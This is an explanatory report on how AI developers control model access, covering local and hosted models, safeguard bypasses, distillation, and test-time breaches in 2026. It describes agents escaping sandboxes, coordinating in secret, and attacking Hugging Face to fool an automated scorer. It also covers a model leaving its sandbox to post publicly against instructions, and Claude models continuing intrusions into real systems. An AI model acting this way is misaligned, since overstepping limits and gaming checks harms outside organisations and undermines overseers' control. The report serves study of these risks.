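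Even without tools, an open server lets strangers use the hardware for free, for instance to write spam, while the owner pays for the electricity. Outsiders can use it like a hosted model, but as with a local model, no provider checks what they do. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard "uncensored" prompts that removed safety restrictions. It measured exposure and did not count cases of abuse, so it is hard to say how much harm has resulted.

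People can easily expose a server by accident. The download page for Muse Glimmer gives one command that makes the model available only on the same laptop and another, for a program called Unsloth Studio, that accepts connections from any network the laptop is on. A home router usually blocks strangers, but a rented server may lack that protection. OpenClaw's regular installation accepts connections only from the same machine, while its container images (ready-made packages that people often use on servers) accept connections from other machines by default, as OpenClaw's *Security* explains.

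### Privacy, continuity and control

People have good reasons to give up a provider's monitoring, the most common being privacy. The brewery can ask about its payroll or a legal dispute without sending the details to another company. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists control over proprietary data among the attractions of self-hosting for businesses and researchers.

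The privacy of a locally run model depends on the rest of the set-up. OpenClaw's *Local models* calls local-only use the "strongest privacy path", but also advises users to keep hosted models configured as a fallback. If the local server crashes, the next prompt may go to Anthropic or OpenAI, along with any private data in it, such as payroll records. OpenClaw also keeps its memory in ordinary text files and a database on the user's disk, where an intruder could read them.

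An agent that can send email can disclose private information without an intruder's help, even if its model runs on the user's own machine. On CI Memories, which tests whether a model shares personal details inappropriately, Muse Glimmer had a violation rate of 26.4%, compared with 12.1% for Gemma4-31B and 53.4% for Qwen3.6-27B.

Local models are also more dependable in some ways. They work during an internet outage, and the developer can't withdraw them, change how they behave or raise the price.

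Finally, the user decides what the model is used for. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, it tried to use hosted models to analyse the attack. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Nobody can give defenders this freedom without also giving it to attackers.

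### Local and hosted models compared

A model's permissions affect the risk of accidents far more than the location of its weights. A local model that is offline or has only a few tools is safer than a hosted model connected to the user's accounts. It also exposes less data than a hosted chatbot.

A local model is probably somewhat more dangerous than a hosted one with the same broad permissions. OpenClaw's developers warn that small or heavily compressed models are easier to manipulate through prompt injection, and that local models run without the provider's filters. Meta found that compressing Muse Glimmer to 17 GB lowered its performance by only 1% on average across 15 common benchmarks, but those benchmarks measure accuracy, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model resists attacks. A local model may therefore be more private but easier to trick, which is a problem for anyone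 who wants an agent to handle sensitive data online.

Deliberate misuse is different because the user sets the permissions. Someone who wants instructions for a crime doesn't need the model to be online. With a local copy, they can also try to remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see the conversation or close their account. This makes a local copy more dangerous in their hands than an equally capable hosted model, even if the copy has no tools. Hosted models are often more capable, though, so a malicious user may have to accept a weaker model to avoid being monitored.

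## What can a developer control while the model stays on its servers?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can decide who uses the model and for what, and it can change those decisions at any time. It has much less control over what customers do with the answers, or over customers who lie about who they are.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

In 2019, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 in several sizes and at first published only the smaller ones, because it worried people would use the larger ones to write convincing fake news. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, calls this a very imprecise way to control how people use a model. The smaller versions were also worse at harmless tasks, and OpenAI could not stop people from retraining the copies they had downloaded.

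OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, differently. In June 2020 it offered the model through an API and kept the weights to itself, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people would use a downloadable GPT-3 to mass-produce disinformation. Companies needed OpenAI's approval to build products on the model. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged more sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. A developer can also loosen such rules later. OpenAI initially wanted to keep other companies from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but in 2022 it launched an open-ended chatbot of its own, ChatGPT.

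Shevlane bases the argument for this arrangement on a model being both information, which people can copy and change, and a tool, which they can use. A developer that can only publish or withhold information has no good option, because people will know either too little to use the model or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive. They published the model without the code that produces text, so users either couldn't use it or found substitute code online and could use it fully. A developer also can't take information back or stop recipients from sharing it.

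Structured access lets people use a model without giving them the underlying information, such as its weights. Shevlane divides the controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who can use the model and for what purpose. Modification and reproduction controls keep people from altering or rebuilding the model, since a user who could retrain it freely could remove the use controls. He thinks developers can apply both kinds to software on a user's machine, for example by encrypting the weights, but calls this an uphill struggle compared with keeping the model on a server.

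*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter essay by Shevlane, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that discovers serious harm from a hosted model can still restrict or withdraw it.

### One request through a hosted service

Suppose the brewery's manager pastes its online shop's code into Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and asks it to look for security flaws. A thief who has got hold of another shop's code could send the same request. Both requests would go through roughly the following checks, though the order varies between providers.

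A provider can require an identity check for an account. The check can keep out people it has already banned or people in countries it doesn't serve, but it misses anyone with a false identity, a stolen password or an account bought from a reseller. It may also fail to establish what the provider needs to know about a user. In June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

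A rate limit then caps how many requests the account can send in a given period. This slows spammers and anyone else who needs a large volume of text, but it doesn't stop the thief, who needs only one good answer.

The next control is input screening, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers check whether the request is potentially harmful. Fable 5's classifiers would probably block both the manager's request and the thief's, because Anthropic set them to block ambiguous requests, including searches for vulnerabilities. The service would tell the user about the block and send the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Input screening misses harmful requests that people have disguised.

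If a request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests. This training can work on topics that no classifier covers, but users can defeat it with a jailbreak, which is a prompt or other technique that gets around a model's safeguards.

Classifiers then screen the output. They can catch working attack code produced by a request that looked innocent, because the code is easier to recognise than the intention behind the request. Screening is less useful when the answer has both good and bad uses. For example, a list of flaws in a shop's code looks the same whether the reader plans to repair or exploit them.

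Logging doesn't block anything by itself, but it gives the provider records to investigate later. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this change as damaging to its relations with customers. Many businesses don't want a provider to store their prompts at all. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic introduced a system for them in September 2026 that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining data. A provider that keeps less data has fewer records to check when it learns of a new kind of abuse.

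Account review looks for patterns across many requests and accounts, and can find abuse that no single prompt would reveal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, and scams and fraud. These cases show that review finds real abuse, but they don't show how much it misses. Review also usually comes too late to stop someone who needs only one answer.

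Finally, the provider can ban the account. The thief keeps whatever answers he already has, and can try to open another account.

Several imperfect checks in a row can give good protection. If three checks each missed one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, one harmful request in a thousand would get past all three. In practice the mistakes are related, because a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to fool one check will often fool the next. Anthropic says that government bodies, outside organisations and its own staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The company still expects someone to find one eventually.

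### Blocking legitimate users

Strict screening mostly affects people who mean no harm, because there are far more of them. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only material in the margin, and needs a much better jailbreak to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic said that Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier model's, and that a classifier it added at the end of June flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

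The brewery would lose little, since Opus 4.8 can probably find the flaws in a small shop's code. Professional defenders would lose more, because their work looks like an attack and they may need the best model available. They may end up using an open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its own break-in.

### Different access for different users

A classifier given only the text can't distinguish a manager from a thief if both send the same request. A provider that has checked who is asking is more likely to tell them apart, which is the main reason to offer different levels of access.

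On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to The Next Web, the company withheld it from general release for that reason. It gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reports that the partners were over 40 technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google.

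With its next models, Anthropic used safeguards to separate the levels of access. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it released on 9 June, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Similarly, OpenAI said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Restricting only the cyber capabilities lets ordinary customers use a new model for non-cyber work, whereas they couldn't use Mythos Preview at all. But this approach depends on the safeguards working, because every customer is sending prompts to a model that has the dangerous capability.

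Restricting access to partners has a different weakness, because it relies on the partners and contractors to keep other people out. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when Bloomberg published, according to Fortune (2026).

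Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no sign that the breach extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The other details rest on Bloomberg's documentation and one person familiar with the matter. If they are correct, outsiders used one of the most restricted models in the world for two weeks. Account review may not have helped much, because it looks for harmful behaviour, which the group reportedly avoided. Nothing in the reports suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out after learning how it got in.

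### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline three days after releasing it. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a US government directive issued under export control powers. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Because the company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, it disabled both models for everyone that day, but kept its other models online.

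Anthropic said that evening that the government's letter gave no specific reason. It later said that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it had written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. It says its tests showed that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the account of the government's reasons also comes from Anthropic.

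While the models were offline, Anthropic trained the additional classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier will block new ones. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, about 18 days after the shutdown (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

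| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government issues its directive, and Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Anthropic had described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company could withdraw the model from all of them in an evening, strengthen the safeguards and restore access without any customer installing anything.

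The directive was about foreigners, but the suspension also cut off Americans, including the security teams that Mythos 5 was meant to help. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to evaluate whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. With nationality checks, Anthropic could have kept the models running for American users, but it would have had to collect more personal information from everyone.

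### Distillation

Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, but they can train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. For example, a company can send a stronger model thousands of programming tasks and train its own coding model on the solutions. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission typically breaks the terms of service.

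The result is a different model that has learned some of the original's behaviour. It may not have learned the original's refusals, and it has none of the provider's filters. The original developer can't withdraw it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax generated over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

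The usual checks struggled partly because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy legitimate customer could easily exceed that, so a rate limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also have hurt ordinary users. The companies also bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

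Input screening could catch little because the prompts were harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. The campaigns stood out because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It has since tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types people had exploited most often.

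None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. The dispute grew in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 in a large distillation effort (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

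China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the US claims, saying that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology).

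The dates partly support that last argument. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks because of the suspension. Moonshot would have had to collect the outputs and train on them in that time. This is possible late in training, but the short time limits how much of Kimi K3's ability could have come from Fable 5. The timing doesn't affect Anthropic's earlier claims, which concern older versions of Claude.

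In September Anthropic also said that Moonshot had secretly sent nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, passed off the answers as Kimi's and probably used them for training. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment, and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused of similar practices, did not respond. One Kimi user had apparently uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras, some of them outside Chinese military facilities, and the footage ended up with Anthropic. If Anthropic's account is right, people who use a hosted service can't always be sure whose servers their data will reach.

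Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, so outside confirmation would be valuable. Its records are good evidence of how many requests it received, but they provide little evidence of how much the answers improved the rival models. Only the companies that trained those models can measure that.

### Who should decide on access?

A company that controls access to a powerful model also has power over everyone who depends on the model. Shevlane raises this objection himself, noting that developers may make bad decisions, favour their own commercial interests or be accountable to nobody.

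He replies, in part, that the decisions don't have to stay with the developers. A government could set rules for access, much as it forbids shops to sell alcohol to children, or an independent body could host models from many developers and decide who gets which capabilities. Outsiders could also study a model without holding its weights by sending their analysis software to the developer, which would run it and return the results.

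He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power as people assume. People who download it can use it, but they gain no say in how others use it. Some tools also mainly help people who are already powerful. Handcuffs are widely available, but that hasn't given ordinary people the power to make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss.

The handcuffs comparison fits surveillance tools, which are useful mainly to people with authority over others, but it fits a general-purpose model less well. A brewery with its own copy of the model doesn't gain power over anyone, but it no longer depends on a provider's decisions in the way that Fable 5's users did in June.

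It is better to hand the decisions to others, but the arrangements in 2026 were still far from what Shevlane had in mind. Anthropic chose the partners that got Mythos Preview, many of them very large companies. A small business could benefit only indirectly, when one of those companies fixed software the business used. The government overruled Anthropic on Fable 5 by letter, but the company said the letter didn't explain the security concern. Customers outside the United States lost access because of a decision by a government they hadn't elected. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, and asked for a transparent process set out in law.

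Anthropic has since begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A published scale would make it harder for a company or a government to act arbitrarily. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so companies that sell access to models would be setting the standard for judging their own safeguards.

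These problems are a reason to give outsiders more say over access, but they don't by themselves justify publishing a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands. Competition also affects how serious the problems are. When Fable 5 went offline, its users could switch to an older Claude model or to GPT-5.5. They would have been much worse off if one company had owned the only model good enough for their work.

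## Can a model that was never released still act in the world?

A hosted service's identity checks, classifiers and account bans apply to its customers. Developers often switch such safeguards off when they test a model on their own systems, and in 2026 several models under test reached other organisations' computers. Some of these models had never been released, while others were already available to customers, but in versions with more safeguards than the copies that reached those computers.

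### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, the agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access.

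OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. This model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but only a few employees used it, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, though the test copies lacked its usual cyber classifiers.

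The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, in May, when agents in training began to leave notes for one another on an internal service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. By 26 May, some of the agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both, but the leaders who handled the later alarms did not know how significant the notes were. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious traffic. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and decided the test could continue.

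The agents' activity overloaded the service on 4 July, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

The new round of tests involved tens of thousands of agents. By 8 July some of them were online again and had set up a new message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

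About 700 of them took part in the attack. On 10 July an agent found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them on the board. The next day agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 of the company's dataset servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained internal passwords and a limited amount of other data. During the attack they also broke into a customer's application running at Modal, a cloud company.

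Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect an external process killed them, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions online. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

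OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that none of this improved the agents' scores, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

Neither account suggests that the agents set out to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then went back to the goal of finding a solution. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

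Impossible tasks were part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. An agent with such a task and a large budget keeps trying, and the longer it runs, the more likely it is to try something it isn't allowed to do. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded such behavior. In one training task, an agent broke into the place where the answer was stored, copied the answer and received a high reward.

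The evidence on the agents' motives has some weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the models involved. They warn that Sol made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had falsified, though the cases the researchers found were small experiments. The message count comes from a stored copy of the board and is probably more reliable than any account of why the agents wrote the messages.

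### Detection and response

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July an alert at OpenAI led staff to agents that were by then taking over part of its research systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

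OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. A developer can stop a model on its own machines at any time, but only if it knows something is wrong.

Once OpenAI found out, it disabled ExploitGym and shut down the family of internal models. It locked away their weights and, on 25 July, stopped all training and inference for the main model and those derived from it. It has since restricted network access from its research systems and required high-risk code from models to run in more isolated sandboxes.

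OpenAI automatically monitors chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and is also extending this monitoring to training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so this is weak evidence of how well they would catch a different one. Staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so a faster alert might not have been enough without the new rule on pausing.

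### The model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI had already had trouble with another unreleased model, built to work on one problem for very long periods. In May the company announced that this model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff tried the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

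The staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then opened a public submission.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the new training method in it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did no obvious harm, since it was a useful idea, but OpenAI couldn't take it back.

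After this and similar failures, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Then it restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub posting at least ten weeks after it happened. The company published its account on 20 July, the same day its security staff linked their own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's improved monitoring had not prevented that attack because it focused on employees' use of models for coding, and much less on research tests such as ExploitGym.

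### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, affecting three organisations.

All six took place in or around the test environment of Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test models. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for customers.

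| Model under test | Available outside Anthropic? | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Yes, with safeguards | A company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Only to selected partners | 15 systems that ran its malicious software, and more of one security company's infrastructure | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and continued |
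| Internal research model (one run) | No | One company's online application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

The second column gives each model's status in July. The earliest runs date from April, so a model may have acted before its release.

In the Mythos 5 case, the model uploaded its malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later treated the date on the machines, 2026, as evidence that the internet it saw was fake.

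Anthropic, Irregular and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had all missed the breaches. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified the organisations on 27 July. It promised to monitor test transcripts more closely and check outside testing companies more strictly. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also reports a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

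Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models behaved best. But three unrelated incidents are too few to show a trend, as the company admits, and even the newest model broke into a real application before it stopped.

### Release was not the cause

Whether a model was public made little difference in these cases. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol were available to customers, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not. All of them had computing power, tools for running commands and a way to reach the network, which is enough for an agent to affect other people's systems. Anthropic's tests allowed network access from the start, while OpenAI's models got past barriers that OpenAI had set up to block it.

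The missing safeguards probably mattered much more. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software that come with its public products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies are vouching for their own products, but Wijk and colleagues also think OpenAI's classifiers would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

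If so, the copy that a customer uses is less likely to attack a stranger by accident than the copy on the developer's test machines. Releasing a model still adds risk, because many more people can try to misuse it.

### Why developers test without safeguards

A developer has to know what a model can do before choosing suitable safeguards. If a classifier blocks the model's attack code during a test, the test measures the classifier and leaves the model's own ability unknown. That ability matters because a customer with a jailbreak, or a thief with the weights, might get past the classifier. Anthropic would have had little basis for withholding Mythos Preview from general release without first finding out how good it was at attacking software.

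Developers also give test agents large budgets, because a short run can understate what a model can do, as the attempts on Erdős's problems showed. Some of OpenAI's agents could use far more reasoning than its public products allow. A developer that gave up such tests would release models without knowing how dangerous they were, and might find out only when an attacker misused one.

Testers can remove much of the danger without distorting the measurement. A monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't interfere with an honest attempt at the task, whereas a classifier may block it. Better isolation doesn't affect the score either, unless the task needs the internet. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were part of the exercise.

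Removing the impossible tasks is harder, because it is often difficult to prove that a task has no solution. Tasks that every earlier model failed are also especially informative when testing a new model. A developer that dropped all 198 unsolved tasks from ExploitGym would have a safer test, but could miss the advance it was looking for. The developer could instead let agents report that a task seems impossible and reward them when they are right, but it would need a way to check those reports.

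### A new kind of risk or ordinary mistakes?

Companies in most industries can test a product without endangering strangers. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the Hugging Face attack was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

Transformer argues that cyberattacks may be only a small part of the danger from internal use. An employee could use a helpful-only version of a model for an attack. Models also write much of the code companies use to build their next models (over 80% at Anthropic, by its own account), so a model could distort research in ways that would be hard to detect. A model that escaped might copy itself to an outside server. None of these things happened in the cases above, but they are reasons to expect worse failures as companies rely more on their own models. State laws so far require little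 of developers on internal use.

On the other side, Anthropic considers its breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's values. ("Harness" is another word for scaffolding.) Claude had instructions to attack a target and false information about where it was. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to similar human failings at OpenAI, where staff missed signs of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. Companies can also correct themselves, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its long-running model from its own staff although no law required it to.

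Configuration errors explain how Anthropic's models got online, and none of the three breaches would have happened if the machines had been properly disconnected. They don't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on in all four runs after recognising in its reasoning that a system was real. They explain even less of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Agents were online again within two days of staff repairing the service. OpenAI accepts that this was both a security failure and misaligned behaviour, meaning that the models acted against what their developer intended.

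The distinction also matters less than it seems, because an agent that keeps searching for a way forward can turn an ordinary mistake into a break-in, and every large network contains mistakes. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 led to a breach, but developers run so many of these tests that three organisations were breached. If the rate stayed the same, more testing would mean more victims.

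Internal use is therefore a serious source of the risk that AI systems will attack outsiders without being told to. It is much less clearly the main source of harm from AI overall, since people also deliberately misuse hosted and downloaded models, and in far greater numbers. Counting known incidents won't show which source causes more harm, because outsiders usually depend on developers to report what happens internally. Hugging Face detected its intruder but didn't learn who was responsible until OpenAI told it. Anthropic found its own breaches only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look.

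## Can model weights leave the developer's servers without permission?

A person with legitimate access can leak a model's weights, an outsider can steal them or, in principle, the model can copy itself to another machine. The developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's machine. As far as anyone has reported, the models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did so remotely, and their weights didn't move.

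### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights for non-commercial research to applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry, and approved access case by case. In March a user of the message board 4chan posted a file that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a network whose users share files directly with one another. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

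Meta did not deny the leak. It said some people had tried to get around its approval process, so it is unclear whether the leaker was an approved researcher. The company sent copyright takedown requests, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline. But BitTorrent has no central copy to take down, and 4chan users said they were already running the model on their own machines.

Takedown requests also work best on people willing to comply with them. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, but withheld its weights while they discussed a release with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules, but it expects wide access to do more good than harm. Meta later published the weights of newer Llama models, which makes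 it hard to tell how much harm the leak did.

Sharing weights with many people is risky even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. If 500 people each had a 1 in 200 chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one of them would leak it is about 92%. A developer that gives its partners access through an API avoids this problem because the partners never receive the weights.

A developer's own staff remain a risk, because some need to work with the weights. Transformer points out that a malicious employee could also use an internal AI system to send that system's weights to a foreign government.

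### RAND's five security levels

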